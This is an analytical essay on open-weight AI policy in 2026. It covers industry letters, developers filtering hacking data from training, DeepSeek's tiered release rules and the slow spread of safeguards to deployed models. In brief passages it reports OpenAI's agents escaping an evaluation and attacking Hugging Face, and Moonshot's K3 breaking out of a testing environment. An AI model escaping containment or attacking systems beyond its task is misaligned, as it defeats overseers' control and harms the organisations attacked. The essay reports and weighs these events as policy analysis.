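K3's release unsettled American companies and officials. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of using distillation to copy American research. Organisations responded on 24 July with an open letter, which had 77 signatories according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. The August version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026),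 has more than 200 signatories, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI but not Anthropic or Thinking Machines.

Much of the letter is about economics. It argues that open weights let companies and public institutions use advanced AI without paying frontier prices for every task, keep control of their data, and avoid depending on one supplier. Many signatories would benefit directly, because they sell chips or hosting, or build products on open models.

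On security, the letter's signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They add that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They ask the government to avoid premature restrictions and to fund computing power and shared testing tools.

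The letter's supporters had a recent example in the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents earlier that month. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which contained real attack commands. Closed models blocked their requests, so the staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers and finished in hours work that would usually take days. The analysis sent no stolen passwords or attack data outside the company.

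Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had also used GLM-5.2 to detect the attack. Hugging Face said that a monitoring system using an unnamed language model detected it, and mentioned GLM-5.2 only for the later analysis. The episode is therefore good evidence that an unrestricted model can speed up an investigation, but it does not show that GLM-5.2 stopped an intrusion.

GLM-5.2 would work with attack code, which helped Hugging Face, and much the same behavior worried SaferAI. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own servers before they need it.

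A closed developer could meet part of this need by giving trusted defenders a version of its model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). But a company that has just discovered an intruder may not have time to apply for access, and may not want to send its passwords to anyone else.

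The attack also supports the letter's claim that closed models can fail dangerously, because OpenAI's agents had escaped from an evaluation. But OpenAI could find its agents and shut them down, which a developer cannot do with private copies of an open-weight model.

### Amodei's reply and the speed of attackers

Dario Amodei answered the letter on 27 July in a post for Anthropic. He denied that the company had ever wanted a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are not the ones likely to misuse them.

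He worried most that an authoritarian government might build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression, whether or not it published the weights. He therefore wanted tighter controls on chips and action against industrial-scale distillation. To deal with misuse, he proposed mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Amodei agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control, but disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence could take years to develop and distribute. He thought testing should determine whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it.

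Some critics accused Anthropic, which sells closed models, of trying to protect its business. That accusation doesn't answer Anthropic's argument, since its proposal would apply to its own models too. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the better objection that Anthropic's statement is ambiguous, because the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If only models without such abilities are a public good, support for open weights may soon exclude the most capable models. Amodei did not say what should happen to an open-weight model that failed a test.

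He also conceded that testing would have to be global and include China. He thought limited cooperation against biological weapons might be possible, since they threaten China too. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' hacking risk covered some closed models but reportedly not yet open ones.

SaferAI's Henry Papadatos was more direct about release, saying the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had argued that a system which stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos called this overstated because attackers such as ransomware gangs can change their tactics in a week, faster than hospitals and other targets can adapt.

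Delangue's argument works best for defences that one company can update centrally and share with many customers, such as the monitoring that caught the intruders at Hugging Face. It is weaker for a hospital with old equipment and a small technical staff, which may struggle to install a fix that already exists. UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, but four to seven months is not long for such a hospital.

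Withholding one developer's weights may not slow attackers much if others keep publishing theirs. Hedlin argues that an American ban would leave open-weight development to China. He proposes that the US government instead promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety. This could give companies and researchers a better option, but it would not stop a criminal from choosing a less restricted model.

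OpenAI signed the July letter, yet on 17 August its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which reports his warning, suggests that the alarm may be overstated, citing K3's failure to take control of a target in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. That result is reassuring about K3 but doesn't show that its successors would also fail.

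The Astral Codex Ten essay disagrees about the timing. It predicts that criminals will use open-weight models for hacking and that governments will react after the first serious damage, well before society stops functioning. It argues that campaigning for a ban before then would use up political support and fail. The essay applies the same reasoning to biological attacks, because most past attempts by terrorists killed nobody and AI should make such attempts somewhat more effective before it makes them vastly more effective. It acknowledges that attempts are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning.

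The essay does not address another drawback of waiting. A ban after the first disaster could stop later releases, but everyone who had downloaded the model that caused the damage would still have it.

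## October to December 2026: developers cut capabilities and set conditions for release

In the autumn of 2026, while governments were still debating what to do about open-weight models, several developers began to limit their own. Moonshot and Tencent removed material about hacking from their training data, Alibaba kept the weights of its newest flagship private, and DeepSeek published rules that could stop it from releasing the weights of future models. Mistral, by contrast, advertised its new open-weight model's skill in cybersecurity.

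### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, on 24 October. While developing it, the company found that hacking material had got into two parts of the training, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. One was the text for mid-training, a stage after the main pretraining that uses more carefully chosen material. The other was the set of reinforcement-learning environments, where the model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Some of these tasks involved research into software vulnerabilities. Moonshot removed the hacking material from both and kept what taught general programming.

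According to The Indian Express, Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot could meet this aim and still publish the best open-weight model for hacking, because the absolute frontier includes closed models.

Moonshot released the weights on Hugging Face on 4 November, the deadline it had set. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute the model, with two conditions. A company that offers the model as a service and earns more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot, and very large products must display the model's name, but neither condition addresses misuse.

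Few people can run Kimi K3.1 Pro at home, but a well-funded group could run it on rented servers. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, according to a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

### How much hacking ability the cut removed

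Moonshot measured the effect with an internal benchmark in which a model has to find and exploit software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, and a similar version trained without the risk-reduction measures scored 90.5%. The Indian Express notes that nobody has independently verified these results.

If the figures are right, the released model still solves about 90% as many problems as the unrestricted version. Comparing two similar versions is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the missing material. The comparison also partly answers whether filtering can limit hacking skill without ruining a model for programming, a question Casper and colleagues had left open. Filtering seems to have limited the skill a little here, but K3.1 Pro still outperformed K3, so the other improvements in its training more than made up for what Moonshot took out.

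One likely reason is that Moonshot started from K3. *Deep Ignorance* had tested models trained from scratch on filtered text, whereas K3.1 Pro inherited whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. Leaving material out of later training can stop a model from learning more, but doesn't make it forget. Training on ordinary programming tasks probably also taught K3.1 Pro some of what the removed tasks would have.

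Moonshot published these cybersecurity scores, in per cent, for K3.1 Pro and some of its competitors:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's internal benchmark | 81.0 | 57.1 | 85.7 | Not given | Not given |
| ExploitBench | 74.7 | 54.4 | Not given | 91.0 | 100 |
| ExploitGym | 20.7 | 15.0 | Not given | 34.5 | 42.4 |

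The cut lowered K3.1 Pro's score on the internal benchmark from above that of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash to below it. The ExploitBench result is more worrying. In July the British and American institutes had measured 32% for K3 on that test, and CAISI had measured 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Different testers ran these evaluations, so the scores are only roughly comparable. But they suggest that K3.1 Pro, even with its training cut back, was better at this kind of task than Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations a few months earlier.

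Moonshot acknowledged that K3.1 Pro can still identify security flaws but said it is less capable of this than other advanced models, according to ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026).

The two headline figures don't measure how the cut affected programming ability. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, close to Opus 5.5's 66.4%. The model is clearly good at programming, but only the same test on the unrestricted version would show whether the cut made it worse.

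The figures also apply only to the model as Moonshot released it. Someone with enough computing power could assemble vulnerability-research tasks and train the model on them. The unrestricted version's 90.5% is perhaps a rough guide to the score they could recover.

### Hy4, GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's closed flagship

Tencent released Hy4 on the day K3.1 Pro's weights came out. The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* calls it an open-source model and reports that Tencent kept only "defensive" cybersecurity content in its training. The company filtered out material on developing exploits, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). Outsiders would need a comparison like Moonshot's to judge how much ability this removed.

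Tencent's line between defence and offence is debatable, because defenders do both reverse engineering and penetration testing. In July, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after closed models blocked its attempts to reverse-engineer an attack. A model never trained in reverse engineering might not have helped either.

Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in August. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November that it had first carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems. This gives defenders time to repair flaws without making the model less useful to them. The warnings help only if the organisations repaired the flaws in time, though, and anyone with the weights can look for others that Z.AI missed.

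Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Ding and Anderson also count Alibaba among the developers that had reduced their models' offensive abilities. Withholding the weights gives more protection than filtering, because Alibaba keeps control of the model. But it had also withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, its 2025 flagship, so the decision isn't good evidence of a new concern about safety.

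### Mistral Large 4 and its safety documentation

Mistral offered a preview of Mistral Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters, through its API on 6 October. It published the weights on 29 October, within the month it had promised, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. In between, it trained the model for three more weeks with reinforcement learning, which it said made the model better at programming and defensive cybersecurity.

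Mistral promoted the hacking skill that Moonshot and Tencent were trying to reduce. It argued that defending software often starts with proving that a flaw is real, which closed models may refuse to do. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reports Mistral's claim that its model solved 93% of Cybench, a set of challenges from security competitions, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused parts of the task. The two low scores reflect how cautious the closed models are in public use and are almost no evidence of how well they can hack.

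Mistral reported that the model refused an average of 96.6% of harmful requests on three tests, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm, and claimed this was the highest rate for any open model. The figure comes from a Russian-language report, *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). news.at describes the figure as the refusal rate for malicious requests about cyberattacks, but JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT cover many kinds of harm, so the broader description is probably right. Either way, it was a large improvement on 2023, when Mistral's first instruction-tuned model complied fully with 64% of XSTest's unsafe prompts.

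A model can have both a high refusal rate and a high Cybench score, because competition exercises don't involve a stated criminal purpose. Neither figure measures what the model could do after someone trained it to stop refusing.

Mistral conceded that the model could make real attacks easier. It warned that anyone running the weights independently must supply their own protections. It also gave partners such as Orange Cyberdefense a specialised version and said it was adjusting its safeguards using data from live monitoring.

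According to news.at, Mistral's documents do not state how the model is classified under the European Union's AI Act. The act relaxes some duties for freely licensed models unless they pose a systemic risk, which regulators presume when training used a very large amount of computing power. Mistral's licence differs from standard open-source licences because anyone who offers the model as a service needs a commercial licence from the company.

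### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December DeepSeek published a summary of a new policy for managing what it calls systemic risks. Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, lists four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. DeepSeek compares each new model with existing ones in each area separately. IT之家 gives the rules for each level.

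| Level | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for release |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may host the model and publish its weights |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, strict mitigation and explicit approval; before publishing weights, DeepSeek must also test the model without guardrails and consider a staged release |
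| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Red-line analysis; DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless it shows and records a sufficient safety margin |

A red line is a limit beyond which DeepSeek considers the risk unacceptable. The safety margin is the distance between that limit and the risk that remains after all protective measures. If the margin is too small, DeepSeek can delay the release, release a different version instead or restrict some of the model's abilities, according to Inc. Russia. An internal ethics committee gives approval at L2.

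DeepSeek decides separately whether to host a model and whether to publish its weights, so it may offer a model through its website or API without letting customers download it. This is sensible because DeepSeek's own tests of R1 had shown that jailbreaks rarely worked on its service but usually worked on the bare model.

For the same reason, DeepSeek plans to test models with the service's protections switched off before it publishes their weights. According to Exame, this shows what a user would get from an unmodified copy. This test is weaker than the worst-case fine-tuning test OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, because the model keeps its trained refusals.

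The policy does not close any particular model. DeepSeek says that openness remains valuable for research, competition and independent safety checks.

### A model that trails overall and leads in one area

Comparing models by area can reveal a danger that a general ranking would miss. For example, Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, scored the preview version of Mistral Large 4 at 38 on its general intelligence index. At least five Chinese open-weight models scored higher, led by Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro with 46. DeepSeek's policy doesn't apply to Mistral's model, but if it did, and if its levels depended on general ability, the model would be in L1.

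Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* also gives scores on three cybersecurity tests and their average. The last column applies DeepSeek's rule to each row, using the models in that comparison.

| Test | Mistral Large 4 preview | Best other open-weight model | Best closed model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-Bench-AA | 51% | 63% | 68% | L1 |
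| DeepsecBench-AA | 16% | 26% | 37% | L1 |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA | 82% | 79% | 78% | L3 |
| Average (Cyber Index) | 50 | 56 | 56 | L1 |

On CyberGym, which tests a cybersecurity task from start to finish, Mistral's model beat every other model in the comparison. If one leading result were enough to trigger stricter rules, a developer would have to carry out the red-line analysis and show a safety margin before publishing the weights, but if it averaged the tests, it could publish the weights under the loosest rules. The method of combining tests therefore matters as much as the definitions of the levels, and a developer should choose it before seeing the scores.

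Refusals complicate the comparison further. GPT-6 Astra scored 0% on CyberGym and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1%, but both refused some of the tasks. If either would score above 79% with its safeguards off, the true frontier is higher and Mistral's model might belong in L2. DeepSeek would need to know the full capabilities of its competitors' models to place a model correctly, but it can usually measure their performance only on tasks they don't refuse.

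### A baseline that moves and a margin DeepSeek judges itself

The boundaries between the levels rise whenever someone releases a better model. Suppose DeepSeek had a model that scored 60% on ExploitBench. In July it would have been in L3, because it would have beaten Mythos Preview's 57.2%, the highest score in CAISI's comparison at the time. By November it would have been in L1, because K3.1 Pro had scored 74.7%. DeepSeek could then have published the same weights without showing the safety margin that L3 requires.

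DeepSeek could reasonably reply that the marginal risk would be small by November, but that argument has the same weakness as it did for gpt-oss. If the best open-weight model is already dangerous, a slightly weaker one can still qualify for the easiest route. Red lines are supposed to set an absolute limit, but the L1 rules do not require a red-line analysis.

In practice, L3 may delay the release of weights more often than prevent it. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, so a model that DeepSeek held back might drop a level within a year.

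DeepSeek also sets the red lines and decides whether a model is far enough from them. It says these limits rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion, according to a Bulgarian news report, *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. The company has to document a model's distance from the red lines only internally. OpenAI also made the final decision about gpt-oss itself, but it published its tests and asked outsiders to criticise them.

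Expert judgement is probably unavoidable for risks like loss of control, which nobody knows how to measure well. But the experts work for a company that benefits from the release, and outsiders can't check their reasoning. DeepSeek could fix much of this by publishing the analysis alongside each model. That would be unusual in China, where nine leading companies had published safety-test results for only 3.6% of their 857 models, according to an October count by the research firm SemiAnalysis cited in the same report.

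### Why developers changed course

In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Moonshot's K3 broke out of a testing environment at UK AISI, though Ding and Anderson report that it did not try to breach other companies' websites. These events may well have made the companies more careful about hacking, but they explain less about why DeepSeek's policy also covers manipulation, biological threats and loss of control.

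On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce published draft export rules covering 40 technologies, including AI, chips and solar power, according to Infobae. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malware, and restrict tools that help discover vulnerabilities. It could also limit the use abroad of large language models that officials consider "world-leading". The bans were still a proposal, but exporters of the listed technologies had to register from the day the draft came out.

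Chinese developers had a reason to prepare for such rules, because anyone abroad can download published weights. DeepSeek's L3 covers much the same models as the draft's "world-leading" category. But the draft can't be the whole explanation, because Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro eight days after the draft appeared and must have started removing data from mid-training and reinforcement learning well before that. Moonshot may have known the rules were coming, or it may have had its own reasons.

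New safety guidance probably influenced what DeepSeek's policy covered. In September the Chinese standards committee TC260 published the third version of its AI safety framework, which warned for the first time that the most powerful models could bypass safeguards and resist being shut down. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* calls DeepSeek's policy a direct result of this change in official thinking. But the policy's four areas also closely match those in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and both documents use the term "systemic risk". DeepSeek may have been writing for regulators in both China and the EU. In early November China's main economic planning agency said it was speeding up work on further safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers.

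Commercial interest explains some of these decisions better than others. It could easily explain why Alibaba kept its flagship closed, since customers who can't download the model have to pay to use it on Alibaba's service. The licences for K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4 similarly make it harder for hosting companies to profit from the models without paying their developers. Commercial interest is a weaker explanation for filtering out hacking material, which makes a model less useful to security companies. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, called this kind of filtering a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but said no method could eliminate a model's risk completely.

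DeepSeek has a commercial incentive to withhold its best weights, because doing so would push customers towards its own cloud service. But many companies chose DeepSeek because they could run its models on their own servers. As Inc. Russia points out, those with confidential data could switch to open models from Moonshot, Alibaba or others. DeepSeek would therefore risk losing customers each time it withheld weights because it judged a safety margin too small.

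## How fast a new safeguard reaches the models in use

DeepSeek's release policy and Moonshot's data cuts apply only to new models, and people keep running the old ones. Better methods for training refusals or filtering training data have the same limitation. They protect people only after a developer uses them in a release, users switch to that release, and the makers of derivative models rebuild on it. Public release dates show roughly how long developers take. There is much less evidence on how long users take to switch, and almost none on how long the makers of derivatives take to rebuild.

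### The wait for the next release

If a developer releases a new version every *m* months and a safety practice becomes ready at a random moment, the average wait for the next release is *m*/2 months. Real releases are less regular. The table lists numbered generations for every family, and for DeepSeek it also includes updates. Several of the later dates come from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of how widely people use open models.

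| Family | Releases | Months between them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | February 2023, July 2023, April 2024, April 2025 | 5, 9, 12 |
| Qwen, from Qwen2 | June 2024, September 2024, April 2025, February 2026 | 3, 7, 10 |
| Gemma, first three | February 2024, June 2024, March 2025 | 4, 9 |
| Mistral Large, from Large 2 | July 2024, December 2025, October 2026 | 17, 10 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1, with updates | December 2024; January, March, May, August and December 2025 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 |

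The gaps between generations of Llama, Qwen and Gemma grew over time. When the gaps *g* are uneven,

average wait = Σg² / (2 Σg)

The average wait between a practice becoming ready and the next release is about 4.8 months for Llama and 4 months for Qwen. This is longer than half the average gap between releases, because a practice is more likely to become ready during a long gap than a short one.

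Alibaba also released an updated Qwen3 in July 2025 and Qwen3-Next that September. If developers could add a safeguard in those releases, Qwen's average wait would fall to 2.4 months. Developers can add new refusal examples in an update of this kind. They can usually apply pretraining data filtering only when they train a model from scratch, because a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is built on an older one, keeps most of what the older one learned.

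These waits are roughly the minimum. A new safeguard has to be ready before the relevant stage of training begins, which may be months before the release, and the developer has to choose to use it. A developer can also end a model family. Meta replaced Llama with a closed model in April 2026, so anyone still running Llama has to switch to a different family to get a newer safeguard.

### Which versions people download

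Lambert and Brand counted downloads from Hugging Face up to 23 May 2026. Older versions have had more time to be downloaded, so the last column shows average downloads per month since release.

| Model | Released | Downloads | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | September 2024 | 133.8 million | 6.7 million |
| Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | 63.0 million | 4.8 million |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | September 2024 | 22.2 million | 1.1 million |
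| Qwen3 32B | April 2025 | 34.1 million | 2.6 million |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 24.8 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek R1, updated | May 2025 | 8.8 million | 0.7 million |

People downloaded the newer Qwen more often than the older one at the larger size, but not at the smaller size, and they downloaded the original R1 more often than its update. The averages cover the whole period since each model's release, so they can't show what people were choosing in May 2026. Still, these figures don't suggest that a new version quickly replaces the old one. The most downloaded model with 7 to 9 billion parameters was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was almost two years old.

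Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. A safeguard that a developer adds only to its largest model would not reach most of those downloads. One distilled version of R1 did not go through the training stage that rewarded harmlessness. It had 24.7 million downloads, almost exactly as many as R1 itself.

Users of hosted models can move much faster. Services such as OpenRouter pass requests on to models run by many hosts, and a customer can often change models by editing a line of code. Llama's share of the text that open models handled on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. Llama may still have had a little use, because Lambert and Brand had figures for only the ten most used models each month. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash came out in December 2025 and had a 27.2% share by January 2026.

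### What a download does not show

Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, including requests from software. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counts each user at most once a day, but its download counts for models from before 2023 are still far too high to reflect actual use. One cause is that vLLM, a popular program for running models, automatically downloads a small version of OPT, a Meta model that hardly anyone uses, when vLLM's developers test their code.

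To exclude this traffic, Longpre and colleagues count a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. This is a sensible way to measure popularity, but it is poorly suited to measuring how long old safeguards stay in use, because it also excludes downloads by people who have a real use for older models.

Download counts can understate use as well. A cloud company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, and some people get their models from other sites, such as ModelScope. The counts also don't record when someone deletes an old version, so a company that downloads Qwen3 for a trial but keeps running Qwen2.5 looks the same as one that has switched.

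Lambert and Brand argue that the available measures of use broadly agree with the download figures. Longpre and colleagues are more sceptical of OpenRouter, which they consider skewed towards models that customers can't get through an API elsewhere. That objection seems right for this purpose, because people who use a service built for switching between models probably switch more than most. Hosting companies could settle part of the question by publishing how many requests each version answers, though those counts would leave out private copies.

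### Derivatives that keep the old safety training

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and linked derivatives to the models they came from. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants, spread over several generations. A new safeguard in the base model reaches the most distant of them only if every developer along the chain rebuilds their model from the updated version of its parent. If each rebuild took two months, a model four steps from the base would get the safeguard eight months after the base model did.

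The ten largest model families in the study grew slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. People therefore keep building on a model for some time after its release, and each new derivative starts with the safety training of the version its maker chose. Lambert and Brand found that Llama and Gemma each still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives through March 2026, even though Meta and Google had released few models in the previous year.

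How far a new safeguard spreads depends in large part on Chinese developers. In September 2025, 63% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face had a Chinese base model, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. By Lambert and Brand's count, Alibaba alone accounted for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026. A good safeguard or a bad mistake in Alibaba's Qwen models would therefore spread unusually far.

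Many users of derivatives will also never see a warning in the original developer's model card, such as advice to move to a safer version. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's model card is about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives have cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated". In about 15% of cases the derivative had a different licence from its parent, usually a more permissive one. Gemma's licence, for example, restricts some uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to include its terms, but derivatives often carry the Apache or MIT licence, neither of which has such rules.

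Laufer and colleagues compared labels and documents, so their results do not show how the derivatives behave. The results also can't show how often people rebuild old derivatives, because a rebuilt model appears as a new one with a new parent, and nothing in the family tree connects it to the model it replaces.

Organisations that specialise in converting other people's models into compressed or more convenient formats could shorten the delay considerably by converting safer versions promptly. Three of them account for more than 22% of downloads of recent models, according to Longpre and colleagues. Many users may therefore have to wait for these organisations to convert a safer version, even after its developer has released it.

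### A worked example

Suppose that each month, 10% of the deployments still on an older version move to the newest one, where a deployment is a copy of the model that someone is running. Then, *t* months after the release of a version with a new safeguard,

coverage = 1 − 0.9^t

The safeguard covers 47% of deployments after 6 months and 72% after 12.

The wait for a release adds 1.5 months on average if the model family gets a new version every 3 months, and 6 months if it gets one a year. One year after the practice is ready, users have had 10.5 months to adopt it in the faster family and 6 months in the slower one. Suppose also that half of all deployments run derivatives, which take their makers 6 months to rebuild.

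| One year after the practice is ready | New version every 3 months | New version every year |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments of the original model with the safeguard | 67% | 47% |
| Deployments of derivatives with the safeguard | 38% | 0% |
| All deployments with the safeguard | 52% | 23% |

These figures use the average wait, which makes the yearly family look slightly better than it should. Averaging over every possible wait lowers the figure for its original model from 47% to 43% and leaves the faster family's at 67%.

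The 10% monthly rate is invented, and the result depends on it. If 3% of the remaining deployments moved each month, coverage of the original model would be 27% in the faster family and 17% in the slower one. At 30% a month, it would be 98% and 88%. So the pace of releases matters most when users update at a moderate rate. If they hardly ever update, extra releases don't help much, and if they update almost at once, even yearly releases reach high coverage fairly soon.

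Some deployments will never move to a model with the new safeguard. If 30% never did, the safeguard could not reach more than 70% of deployments.

### When a later release drops the safeguard

Frequent releases spread whatever is in the newest version. In the example, the faster family gets the safeguard after 1.5 months. Suppose the version released at 7.5 months leaves it out, perhaps because the developer changed its training recipe and did not rerun an old test. By then the safeguard covers 47% of deployments of the original model. From that point, 10% of those still covered move each month to a version without it:

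coverage at 12 months = 47% × 0.9^4.5 ≈ 29%

The yearly family, which got the safeguard later and has had no release since, is at 47%. Six months later, the faster family has fallen to about 15% and the yearly family has risen to 72%.

Some newer models did worse than older ones in outside tests, and R1 was easier to jailbreak than V3. A company that always installs the latest version can therefore lose a safeguard without knowing it had one. Users who never update keep the safeguards they have, along with any flaws.

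### Fast releases and time for testing

A developer could catch a regression like this by testing before release, but testing takes time. In the example, holding each version back for an extra month would lower the faster family's coverage after a year from 67% to 63%. Failing to notice a dropped safeguard would lower it to 29%. On coverage alone, the extra month is worthwhile if it has more than about a one in ten chance of catching such a failure. The case for waiting is stronger if testing might also reveal a dangerous capability.

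A longer hold would reduce coverage further, to 38% in the example if it lasted six months. In 2023 Chinese companies delayed releases by three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*. Sheehan says that companies still have to run and submit a battery of tests, but that the overwhelming majority of the work concerns political and social content. Developers can therefore spend a lot of time on testing without learning much about whether a model helps with hacking or biological weapons.

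Recent releases left outsiders little time to test hosted models before the weights were public. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2 three days after giving the model to subscribers, Moonshot took 11 days for K3.1 Pro, and Mistral took 23 days for Large 4. Developers presumably test for longer in private, but an outside group that needs a month to test a hosted model properly would not have finished before the weights were published in any of these cases.

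Outside results can also arrive after people have switched to a newer version. DeepSeek published its safety evaluation of R1 nearly four months after it had updated the model. When releases come every three months, a careful study may always describe the previous version. A partial remedy is to rerun a fixed set of tests on every update and save slower work, such as worst-case fine-tuning tests, for new generations and large jumps in ability. This would catch a dropped safeguard quickly but could miss a new kind of failure.

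### How practices pass between developers

The example so far covers only one model family. A practice reaches many more people if other developers adopt it, and they can learn about it in several ways.

Papers are the most obvious way for a new safeguard to spread between developers. Leading Chinese laboratories, with some exceptions, publish details of their models, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China. A paper can explain a method well enough for others to try it, but most developers keep their safety examples private, so a rival adopting the method still has to produce its own.

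Public data removes that obstacle. Anyone can train on the safety examples in Ai2's Tülu 3 recipe, which Ai2 reused for OLMo 2. But any gaps in the examples carry over to the models trained on them.

Distillation can pass on a practice without anyone deciding to adopt it. Vicuna, for example, picked up refusals from ChatGPT. Distillation transfers the behaviour but not the reasons for it or the tests that would show where it fails.

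Developers can be slow to adopt a practice even after another developer has described it publicly. Seven months after OpenAI reported its worst-case fine-tuning test of gpt-oss, Casper and colleagues still knew of no similar test of another frontier open-weight model. Thinking Machines ran one on Inkling, released in July, 11 months after gpt-oss. Its chief executive, Mira Murati, was formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, so the idea may have spread through people as well as through papers.

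Publishing weights seems to have spread faster than new safeguards have. Nearly every notable Chinese model of 2025 was open, and Chinese engineers and executives repeatedly credited DeepSeek's example, according to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025). Baidu's chief executive had argued for closed models, but the company released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025, a change that The Decoder attributes to competition from successful open models. Publishing weights visibly wins users, but a worst-case fine-tuning test costs money and may produce a reason not to release the model, so competition alone gives developers little reason to adopt such tests.

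### Telling copying from parallel work

Two developers can do the same thing without one copying the other. Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini on 20 November 2026, and within about a week Willison noted that Z.AI's GLM-5.4 used the same unusual design, a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times. Neither company could have trained a new model within a week of seeing the other's release. They may have read the same research, or had the same reason to want a deeper network without more parameters.

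Tencent released Hy4, trained with limited hacking material, 11 days after Moonshot announced its own cuts to such material for K3.1 Pro, so Tencent must have chosen its data before the announcement. Both companies faced the same pressures and could easily have reached the same decision separately. The release dates don't rule out that they heard about each other's plans privately.

It is less clear whether Meta took the idea of using borderline prompts for Llama 3 from Röttger and colleagues. They had earlier suggested such a remedy for over-refusal, but Meta had already noticed the problem in Llama 2 and might well have arrived at the remedy alone.

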